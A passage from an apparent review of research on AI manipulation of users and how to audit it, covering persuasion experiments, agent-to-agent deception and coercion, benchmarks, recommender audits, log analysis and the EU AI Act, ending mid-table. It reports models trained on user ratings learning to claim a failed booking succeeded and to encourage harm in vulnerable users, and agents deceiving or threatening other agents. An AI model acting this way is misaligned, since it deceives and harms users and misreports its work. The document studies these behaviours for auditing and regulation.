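Akbulut and colleagues estimated process harm by propensity, the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on a person's surroundings, casting doubt on that person's perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They estimated outcome harm by efficacy, which is how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group.

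### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three subjects in Britain, the United States and India. On public policy, people discussed a proposal such as a reform of farm subsidies. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements. Everyone gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, and then did one of three things:

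- chatted with a model whose instructions were to promote one side and use manipulative cues,
- chatted with a model whose instructions were to promote one side covertly, but not to deceive anyone, or
- read information cards that favoured one side.

Participants then gave their view again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or donating, investing or spending part of a bonus.

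The results are odds ratios. Of the 435 people who read cards arguing against the fund they had favoured, 153 switched funds and 282 didn't, so the odds of switching were 0.54. Of those who chatted with the model instructed to manipulate, 327 switched and 175 didn't, so the odds were 1.87. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that people were as likely to switch after the chat as after reading the cards. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the model instructed to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a goal.

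| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Moved further towards the side they already favoured | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects on belief were large in finance, moderate in policy and mostly absent in health. The effects on behaviour were smaller, and only the petition figures and the finance figures for money are clearly above 1. In health, the model with only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. This may be due more to the cards than to the model, since the health cards looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards on the other subjects. As with the ticked box, the size of the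 influence depends on the baseline.

Results also differed by country. The study gives no odds ratios for each country, but it compares how often people in each one changed their views or acted, with all three conditions pooled. People in India differed significantly from the British or the Americans in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in only five. In health and policy, the Indian participants made more commitments even though fewer of them strengthened their views. These figures include people who only read cards, so they show that the populations responded differently to the tasks, but not where the AI's own effect was strongest.

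### Propensity does not predict efficacy

A second language model checked every reply in the public policy chats for manipulative cues. It found them in 30.3 percent of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 percent of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet the two models didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes in these chats, although the first should have been much more effective if the cues were what changed people's minds.

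Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to adopt the model's position in chats that contained them. People were more likely to adopt it in chats where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on outside sources. The cues were not randomised, though, and a model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

The judge is also a weak point. It judged 95 percent of clear examples correctly, but on a harder set it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time. It also scored only the policy chats, so nobody counted the cues in finance and health, where the model instructed to manipulate did significantly better on three of the eight outcomes. The safest conclusion is that neither a count of cues nor a test on people can replace the other.

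The efficacy measure has a more basic limit, which is that it counts any change of mind. Suppose someone moves their savings out of the risky fund because the model truthfully points out that it could lose a quarter of its value. By the study's measure, this is a success for the model, just as it would be if the model had frightened them with a lie. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy". The policy results suggest that much of what they measured was ordinary persuasion, since the model with only a goal did about as well although 91 percent of its replies contained none of the cues. (One-sided arguments aren't among the eight cues, however, so these replies needn't have been fair.)

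### Giving the choice a right answer

One way to separate harmful influence from other influence is to decide in advance which option is best. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in a randomised trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant read about a hypothetical user's needs and rated four options before and after a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the financial scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker, one option met the user's needs and budget. The others were a product that might not exist, one that was too expensive, and one with a low price but costly subscriptions. The emotional scenarios, such as a quarrel with a friend, offered one healthy way of coping and three unhealthy ones.

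A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal, worth 100 points, of getting the person to prefer a particular harmful option. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

| Switched to a harmful option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial scenarios | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional scenarios | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

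The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for finance, 35.8 percent for the neutral agent and 62.3 percent for the agent with the hidden goal, which would make the effect about 26 points instead of 33, still a large effect. The list of strategies made no difference to these rates, which fits DeepMind's finding that more manipulative cues don't reliably change more minds. But even the agent without the list was given the participant's personality traits and told to consider the weaknesses that went with them.

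Unlike DeepMind's design, this one can be used to distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, but it relies on the researchers' judgement of what is best. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary person. A lie that led someone to the best option would count as an improvement, although it would be manipulation under Renzo's definition.

### Checking the facts

Another approach is to measure persuasion of every kind and check separately whether the system told the truth. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers then compared the participants' opinions with those of a control group and checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy.

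The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. However, claims were less accurate when the AI was told to supply facts and evidence. With that instruction, 62 percent of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other instructions.

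The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it persuaded people no better. More likely, a model that makes many claims runs out of true ones. This result is awkward for the definitions because a person may change their mind after seeing a lot of evidence, some of it false, and an average doesn't show whether the false part mattered to them. The fact-check would catch the lie about the hospital stay in the insurance case, but it would find no fault with an assistant that told only the truths favouring plan C.

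Opinions may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a chat with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight instructions given to the models, the one to use information changed opinions most but increased signing least. Across the eight, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero.

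Eight is a small number for a correlation, and the effects on signing ranged only from 16 to 24 points, so there was little variation to explain. Still, a test of beliefs alone would miss people who act without changing their minds, such as the woman who buys plan C to stop the nagging.

### What concealment adds

If manipulation is hidden influence, an experiment should compare the same influence when it is hidden and when it is disclosed. Salvi and colleagues did this in their e-book study. When people were warned and the sponsored books were labelled, 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuading chatbot, not significantly fewer than the 61.2 percent who did so without a warning. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the figure fell to 40.7 percent.

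Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent made it less persuasive, presumably because it had to hold back, but also made its influence harder to notice. With that instruction, 14.6 percent of people reported any bias, compared with 22.3 percent when the chatbot was persuading without it.

Most of this influence persisted despite the label, so it wasn't manipulative on the view that influence is manipulative when it works only because people don't know about it. However, many people in the labelled group failed to pick out the promoted books afterwards, so they may not have taken in the label. When the researchers later explained the experiment, the share of people in the persuasion groups who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about five percentage points.

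The effect of hidden persuasion was far smaller when people could talk about whatever they liked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. For some of them, it argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, after which their views had moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

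The main reason was lack of opportunity. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40 percent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned. If the hidden instruction had no effect on them, its effect on the rest was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06, which is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the same were true here, 0.36 would shrink to about 0.14, which is four times the hidden effect. The comparison is good evidence that experiments in which people must discuss a topic overstate how much a chatbot could covertly change political opinion, but weaker evidence about shopping,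 where the customer raises the subject.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents

None of these experiments with people tests coercion. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) could include threats because the target was another AI agent. The paper defines persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, deception as introducing false information, and coercion as making threats and imposing penalties. The researchers instructed an influencing agent to use one of the three.

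In three of the settings, the agent needed the target to approve a request that the target had reason to reject. Instructing the agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, instructing it to persuade raised the rate by 19, and instructing it to coerce raised the rate by 6. Part of each increase occurred because agents given these instructions could try again after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

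In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users.

| Instruction | Got its preferred time | Ended without a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without these instructions, the agent got its preferred time in 2.7 percent of runs. Persuasion and coercion therefore often worked, but they also often ruined the negotiation. Measuring only how often the agent won would leave out this harm to both users.

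The three kinds of influence were hard to keep separate. In the approval settings, 57 percent of the conversations meant to test honest persuasion contained a false claim, as did 42 percent of those meant to test coercion. When Smith and colleagues excluded the persuasion runs that broke the rules, the effect of persuasion stayed about the same, so the false claims don't explain the effect. Some agents also made confident claims about things they had no way of knowing, which Bonnet and colleagues call smooth-talking in their logic. The deception figures leave these claims out because the scorer didn't count them as false.

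It is also unclear whether the threats coerced anyone. Nozick's conditions require that the target comply partly to avoid the penalty. Target agents that approved a request sometimes mentioned the threats or their consequences, but never as a reason for approving. They may have approved because of the arguments that came with the threats, or left out their real reason. A language model's response to a threat is also a poor guide to how a frightened person would respond.

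### Systems that learn to manipulate

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to influence someone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether an incentive alone would lead a model to do so. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive ratings from simulated users.

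In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, the model played a therapist. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and encourage their behaviour, while treating the others properly. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

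The users were simulated, and the researchers had written hints of gullibility into the vulnerable ones' backgrounds. The closest test with real people came the next year, in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. With open models, this made the conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had rewarded inaccuracy. The effect is in the same direction as the earlier result, but it is far milder than lying about a booking, and choosing among replies is a weaker pressure than retraining the model.

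### Benchmarks without human subjects

Tests on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many developers use benchmarks, which grade a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts. DarkBench, from 2025, tests single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as sycophancy and tactics to keep users from leaving. It could detect one nagging message but not that the same message comes every day.

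*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,000 simulated requests to test six behaviours that support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. Language models write the requests and grade the replies, starting from ten points and deducting for each fault. One behaviour is asking clarifying questions, and the tested model loses four points if its questions miss the most important unknown. This rule would penalise the assistant in Li's headphone experiment.

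Another of the behaviours is avoiding value manipulation. The simulated user has an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scores well if it helps the user act on the odd value and badly if it steers the user towards the money. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest on this behaviour. The low scores could mean they push conventional values on people, but a model could also score badly by honestly saying what the palindrome will cost and recommending against it. Most definitions wouldn't call that manipulation, because the model is giving a reason. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency.

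Akbulut and colleagues object that benchmarks can't show whether manipulation succeeds, because that depends on a real person's response. This is right about outcome harm, but it's less of an objection for process harm, which by their own definition occurs whether or not anyone changes their mind. A bigger problem is that simulated users may not bring out the same behaviour from a model as real ones. In DeepMind's chats about policy, a model instructed to manipulate used a manipulative cue in 64.5 percent of its replies to simulated participants, more than twice the rate with real people.

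Benchmarks can also miss manipulation. If a model manipulates only 2 percent of users, a test with 100 users drawn at random has a 13 percent chance of including none of them. If the model manipulates only users who seem vulnerable, a test without such users will find no manipulation. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

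### The eight acts

The table shows which of the insurance assistant's acts each design could detect if adapted to health plans with its measures unchanged.

| Study | Could detect | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, efficacy | True fact, falsehood and one-sided truths, without telling them apart; nagging within one chat | Hidden plans, long form, default, changed preferences |
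| Akbulut and colleagues, propensity | Nagging that uses guilt or false urgency | The other seven |
| Sabour and colleagues | True fact, falsehood, one-sided truths and nagging, and whether they lead to a better or worse plan | Hidden plans, long form, default, changed preferences |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | True fact and one-sided truths, without telling them apart; falsehood, by fact-checking | Hidden plans, long form, default, nagging, changed preferences |
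| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | True fact, falsehood, one-sided truths and nagging, without telling them apart | Hidden plans, long form, default, changed preferences |
| Salvi and colleagues | True fact, falsehood and one-sided truths, without telling them apart; the order of a list, which is a frame like the default | Hidden plans, long form, repeated nagging, changed preferences |
| Velez and colleagues | True fact, falsehood and one-sided truths over eight weeks; changed preferences, if they show up as changed opinions | Hidden plans, long form, default, nagging |
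| Smith and colleagues | Falsehood; true fact and one-sided truths together, as persuasion; nagging, if it imposes a cost | Hidden plans, long form, default, changed preferences |
| Williams and colleagues | Falsehood and one-sided truths | The other six |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | An attempt to change preferences in a single reply | The other seven |

The lie about the hospital stay plays down a danger. DeepMind's count of cues misses it because the cues include exaggerating a danger but not playing one down.

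None of these experiments detects the hidden plans or the long form, because they vary what a system says without changing the person's options. Researchers could easily change the options too. In DeepMind's finance task, they could leave one fund off the screen for some participants, or make them answer three pages of questions before choosing it, and count how many still chose it.

Changes in preferences are harder to measure. Velez and colleagues ran the longest experiment, but it measured support for a basic income, which depends on what people think the policy would do as well as on what they value. To isolate act 8, researchers would have to tell people exactly what each plan costs, at the start and again months later, and see whether they chose differently given the same facts.

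## Auditing a deployed system's influence on its users

An auditor has to study a system as its operator runs it, often without the operator's help, whereas an experimenter can choose the task, write the system's instructions and pay participants. Before measuring anything, the auditor must choose a baseline, an outcome, a population and a kind of influence to look for, and each choice can change the audit's conclusion.

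The ticked box in the insurance case scored from 0.10 to 0.50, depending on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues warn against comparing people with themselves before they used the system, because people change anyway, often for the better. By this standard, a news recommender that kept its readers informed would look harmful because their beliefs had changed.

The outcome an auditor measures could be what the assistant shows people, what they believe, what they buy, or how well the purchase suits them. The population matters because a large effect on a few people can look small in an average. If the assistant preselects plan C for one customer in ten, and 40 percent of those customers switch to C as a result, C's overall share rises by 4 points. The kind of influence determines which records to collect. The auditor needs the screens customers saw to find plans the assistant hid from them,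 the conversations to find lies, and answers from the same customers months apart to find changed preferences.

It is best to write these choices down in advance, because an auditor who tests 20 outcomes at the usual 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm even if the system has no effect.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, combine most of these choices in one formula:

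P = sup<sub>f ∈ F</sub> (1/|U|) Σ<sub>u ∈ U</sub> E[dist(z(u), z<sub>f</sub>(u))]

U is the population, and z(u) is what person u does now. F is the set of actions the firm could take, and z<sub>f</sub>(u) is what the person would do if the firm took action f. "Dist" measures how different the two are, E averages over chance, and "sup" picks the action with the largest effect. Performative power is how much people would change, on average, if the firm took the action that changes them most.

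Suppose the insurance assistant currently shows a plain list, and people split 50/30/20 between plans A, B and C. Let the distance be 1 if a person buys a different plan and 0 if not. If the operator's only other option is to preselect C, which would switch 40 of every 100 people to C, its performative power is 0.4. If it could also hide A and B, the 80 people who want those plans would end up with C, and its power would be 0.8. The auditor must therefore specify which actions the operator could realistically take.

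Unlike the total variation distance, this measure counts people who switch in opposite directions. But an experiment can only compare groups, which gives a lower bound on the measure. Testing a single action also gives a lower bound, because some untested action might have a larger effect.

Hardt and colleagues proposed performative power as a measure for competition law, where a platform's market is often hard to define. An investigator can estimate it without knowing the platform's prices, rivals or goals. In their model, a monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, while two firms that offer perfect substitutes may have none. They also prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from trying to steer people, so it can do nearly as well by predicting their behaviour from existing data.

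Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power for online search without the search companies' help. They wrote a browser extension that, at random, either rearranged each page of results or left it unchanged before the user saw it. This took about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks while searching Google and Bing as they normally would. The extension recorded the positions of their clicks but not their search queries.

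On Google, the top result received 43 percent of clicks in its usual place and 24 percent when it swapped places with the second, a loss of about 44 percent of its clicks. It lost more than half when it moved down two places. The largest effect was on searches for which Google normally shows a box of shopping results. On those searches, the top result received 66 percent fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with ads and boxes than when it stayed first on a page without them.

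The experiment grew out of a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service over rivals. To show how the results might help in such a case, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a rival that gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, with 70 percent of those visitors arriving when it is among the top two results. If Google could take away about 53 percent of the clicks on those results, it could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 percent, of the rival's traffic.

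The researchers had personally contacted the volunteers, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. The Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a result that moved down two places, which is some reassurance. Clicks also don't show whether people take a high position as advice or simply stop at the first acceptable result, which is a more important limit. Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than its replacements did there, so the ranking steers people but also partly reflects what they want.

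An auditor could use a similar extension to untick plan C or reorder the plans on the insurance assistant's page. Conversations are harder to audit this way, because an extension can delete a sentence but can't determine what the assistant would have said instead.

### Accounts that differ in one respect

A browser extension also needs volunteers, whose habits vary with their age, income and politics. If a platform treats older people differently, it may be responding to their age or to what they click on. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated these two possible causes by running 1,120 accounts on the social network X in November 2024.

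They wrote 14 personas, each with a background and political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts. OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled the accounts, and for each post it decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The 80 accounts had the same instructions, but a quarter of them displayed a different age, a quarter a name suggesting a different gender, and a quarter a different location. The last quarter stayed as they were. For persona p and change k, the quantity of interest is

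τ = E[Y | change k, behaviour p] − E[Y | no change, behaviour p]

where Y is, for example, the share of toxic posts that X shows the account. GPT-4o may be a poor imitation of a person, but if its quirks add the same amount to both terms, they cancel.

The changes made little difference when averaged over all the personas. Two of 18 effects passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. When Morosini and colleagues looked at each persona separately, 26 of 252 effects passed the threshold, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The same change could increase one kind of post for one persona and reduce it for another, so averaging hid these effects. Each group had only 20 accounts, so this is good evidence that X's response differs between users but weak evidence about any particular persona.

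Overall, X's algorithmic feed showed the accounts 39 percent more toxic posts and 23 percent more right-leaning posts than a feed of recent posts from the accounts they followed, with no significant difference in left-leaning posts.

This method would be useful for the insurance assistant. An auditor could create two accounts with the same health and budget, give one a postcode in a rich area and the other a postcode in a poor area, and see whether the assistant recommends C more often to one of them. Because the auditor wrote each account's needs, they would also know which plan suited it. A real platform lacked that record in the headphone experiment described earlier.

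Test accounts can't show how the recommendations affect people. If an account controlled by GPT-4o buys C after a guilt trip, that is evidence only about GPT-4o's behavior. The accounts on X were also new, and the platform might rely less on age or location once it has data on someone's habits.

### Switching components off

An auditor with access to a system's internals can investigate which part caused a recommendation. One method is to switch off each part in turn and see whether the recommendation changes, but this fails if another part would have had the same effect. Suppose the operator of the insurance assistant instructs it to recommend C and also gives C a bonus in the ranking, and either is enough to put C first. Switching off only the instruction or only the bonus changes nothing, so an auditor who relied on this method would wrongly conclude that neither was responsible.

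*FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with a definition of responsibility from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. A part is responsible for an outcome if switching it off changes the outcome, either on its own or after other changes that leave the outcome the same. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed. In the insurance example, the instruction and the bonus each need one other change, so each has a responsibility of one half.

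FunnelAudit's main example is a film recommender that left *Mary Poppins* out of a user's top ten. Nine methods suggest films, a formula merges their suggestions, and a final model ranks the 200 that remain. *Mary Poppins* came 15th. One of the nine methods had never suggested it, and switching off that method alone still left the film out. But when three other methods were also off, switching it off moved the film up to sixth place, because its suggestions had been helping competing films. Its responsibility is one quarter, or 1/(1 + 3), because three other methods had to be off before switching it off brought the film into the top ten. FunnelAudit reruns all the later stages after every change, since switching off one method alters what the others contribute to the final list.

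Li and colleagues looked for every part that was responsible for an item appearing or not appearing in 258,809 cases from three film and shopping datasets. Switching parts off one at a time found between 0.36 and 7.45 percent of the responsible parts, depending on the data and the recommender. This is a strong reason for caution about testing parts one at a time, although the study's definition of responsibility is broad. It can count a part as responsible because of what would happen in a configuration that nobody would ever run.

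The recommenders were reconstructions of a published design, not products in use. Nine parts give 512 combinations to check, and each additional part doubles that number. The result concerns only what the system displayed. Li and colleagues say that it doesn't establish intent or legal liability, and it can't show whether the user would have watched the film.

### Conversation logs

Logs are the most direct record of what a system and its real users said to each other. The largest published analysis of such logs comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used other AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually.

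They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

1. the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. their value judgments are not true to their own values, or
3. their actions don't fit their values.

An interaction with an AI is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in one of these directions. The definition doesn't require intent or concealment, so an honest mistake by the AI can count. Losing a skill is not disempowering by itself. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is no less empowered.

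A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

| Potential | What it means | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could distort the user's beliefs | It confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user delegates moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
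| Action distortion | The user delegates actions that depend on values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

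The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 percent. They found none for value judgments, but someone whose values have shifted may have no reason to complain. People may also regret a message without telling the chatbot.

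In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This was true even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, though not when they had acted and regretted it. An auditor who relied on satisfaction scores would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

Auditors can't tell from logs what would have happened without the AI. A man who tells Claude that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and he might have found the same encouragement on a forum. The analysis also covers single conversations, so it can't track a person over months. Finally, the classification is rough. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 percent of the conversations used to check it, but there are only four levels, so a "moderate" case rated "mild" would count as agreement.

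### What EU law requires an auditor to prove

The EU's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques in general, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A practice breaks the ban only if it meets every element of one of these provisions. The table paraphrases the text the EU adopted in 2024.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
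|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
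| Harm | Significant harm to the person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Significant harm to the person or another person, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

The first draft of the Act mentioned only subliminal techniques. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) explained why this was a poor choice. In psychology, a subliminal stimulus affects people without their noticing that they perceive it. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that keeps a truck driver at the wheel for too long. But such effects, if they exist, are weak and seldom last more than a tenth of a second. A sound that one driver can't hear may also be audible to another.

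This narrow meaning also leaves out most of the influence that worries people. Uber discouraged drivers from logging off with messages they could plainly read, such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings." Bermúdez and colleagues therefore proposed a wider definition, in which a technique is subliminal if people are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions and values. That could include almost any advertisement, since few of us can explain how advertisements affect us. To limit the definition, Bermúdez and colleagues would also check whether the technique significantly reduces people's ability to act on their values.

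The final text answers much of this criticism by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques, but the word "purposefully" makes it harder to apply to an assistant that learned to nag during training when nobody wanted it to. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the Commission's guidelines, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) suggests looking for purpose in the system's behaviour, using the same ideas of incentive, intent and covertness as Carroll and colleagues. The test for intent described earlier, which varies only the operator's payment for C, would work here.

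To prove distortion, an auditor must show that a person took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That requires a baseline, and a randomised comparison can provide one only for a group. Franklin and colleagues object that the law protects behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants now, and the resulting behaviour might come much later. In act 8, an auditor could not identify a distorted decision until the woman bought C.

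The insurance case also shows how uncertain "significant harm" is. Suppose the assistant's lie about her risk gets the woman to buy C instead of A. Her expected loss is only 200 dollars, but if she goes to hospital, which has a one-in-five chance of happening, she pays a total of 6,200 dollars instead of 2,000. Among 1,000 customers who fell for the lie, about 200 would each lose 4,200 dollars. The Act doesn't say how large a loss must be to count as significant. An auditor should report both the average loss and the large ones, along with how many customers could not afford the large ones.

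Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time but doubts that it will prevent harm from long, seemingly trivial chatbot conversations. Krook adds that labelling a chatbot as an AI may not help, because people can become attached to it anyway, and some evidence suggests that labels increase their trust. An audit that reviews logged conversations one at a time would also miss harm that accumulates across them.

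The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* reports. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. They are not binding, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that they are meant to guide both the authorities that enforce the Act and the companies that must obey it. For a banned practice, national authorities can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had powers over the providers of general-purpose models, but a complaint about an insurance assistant built on such a model would usually go to a national authority.

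### An audit of the insurance assistant

Suppose a regulator suspects that the assistant is steering people towards C. The auditor recruits people who need insurance and randomly gives each of them one of three versions:

- a neutral list of the three plans, with no advice and nothing ticked,
- the assistant as the operator runs it, or
- the same assistant without the sponsor's goal of selling C.

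To give the choice real consequences, the auditor could promise to give one in fifty participants the plan they choose, plus whatever is left of 2,000 dollars after paying for it. A recipient who picked C would still gain 800 dollars now and risk a large bill later.

The number of people depends on how small an effect the auditor wants to detect. To find a rise in C's share from 20 to 30 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, each group needs

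n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

people, or 870 in all. If the auditor compares the deployed assistant with both of the others and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, each group needs about 350. Small effects are much more expensive. A rise from 20 to 23 percent would take about 2,900 people per group, so an audit of ordinary size would probably miss a lie that fools three people in a hundred.

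Before anyone sees a plan, the auditor asks each person about their health, savings, preferred clinic, and how much a large bill would matter, then uses the answers to work out which plan suits them best. The auditor needs to write these questions because an assistant that asked only about price would produce a record in which plan C suits everyone.

The auditor then measures how often each plan appeared, what people chose, and how many chose the plan that suited them. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

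| Measure | Neutral list | Deployed assistant | Without the sponsor's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw plan A | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Chose A / B / C | 50 / 30 / 20 | 42 / 28 / 30 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Chose the plan that suited them | 60% | 55% | 72% |

C's share is 10 points higher with the deployed assistant than with either alternative. With 290 people per group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the true rise is probably between 3 and 17 points. If the assistant discouraged nobody from buying C, about a third of the people who bought C while using it would otherwise have bought something else.

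The last row shows why the audit needs two baselines. Without the sponsor's goal, the deployed assistant would have led 72 percent of people to the right plan. The goal lowered that share by 17 points, mostly by taking away help that the assistant was able to give. An audit that used only the neutral list as a baseline would find a drop of just 5 points, which could easily be chance, and the operator could argue that its assistant does no harm.

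Removing the goal may be difficult. If it is a line in the assistant's instructions, the operator can delete it. If the operator also gave C a bonus in the ranking, the operator must remove both, for the reason FunnelAudit illustrates. If the operator trained the assistant on sales, the trained behavior may remain after the instructions are deleted, and the third group would then make the deployed assistant look better than it is.

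A fourth group could test whether the influence depends on being hidden. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. When on-screen messages described the AI's tactics and possible motives during the chat, people's beliefs moved 78 percent less towards that aim. The label in the e-book experiment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because many people did not take it in. The auditor should make the disclosure hard to miss and check that it doesn't make people distrust everything the assistant tells them, including the truth about A.

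This is what the three measures would reveal about each of the eight acts, if the assistant did only that one.

| Act | What the three measures would show | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drops A and B | Fewer plans shown, more people choosing C | A check of whether people could find the plans elsewhere |
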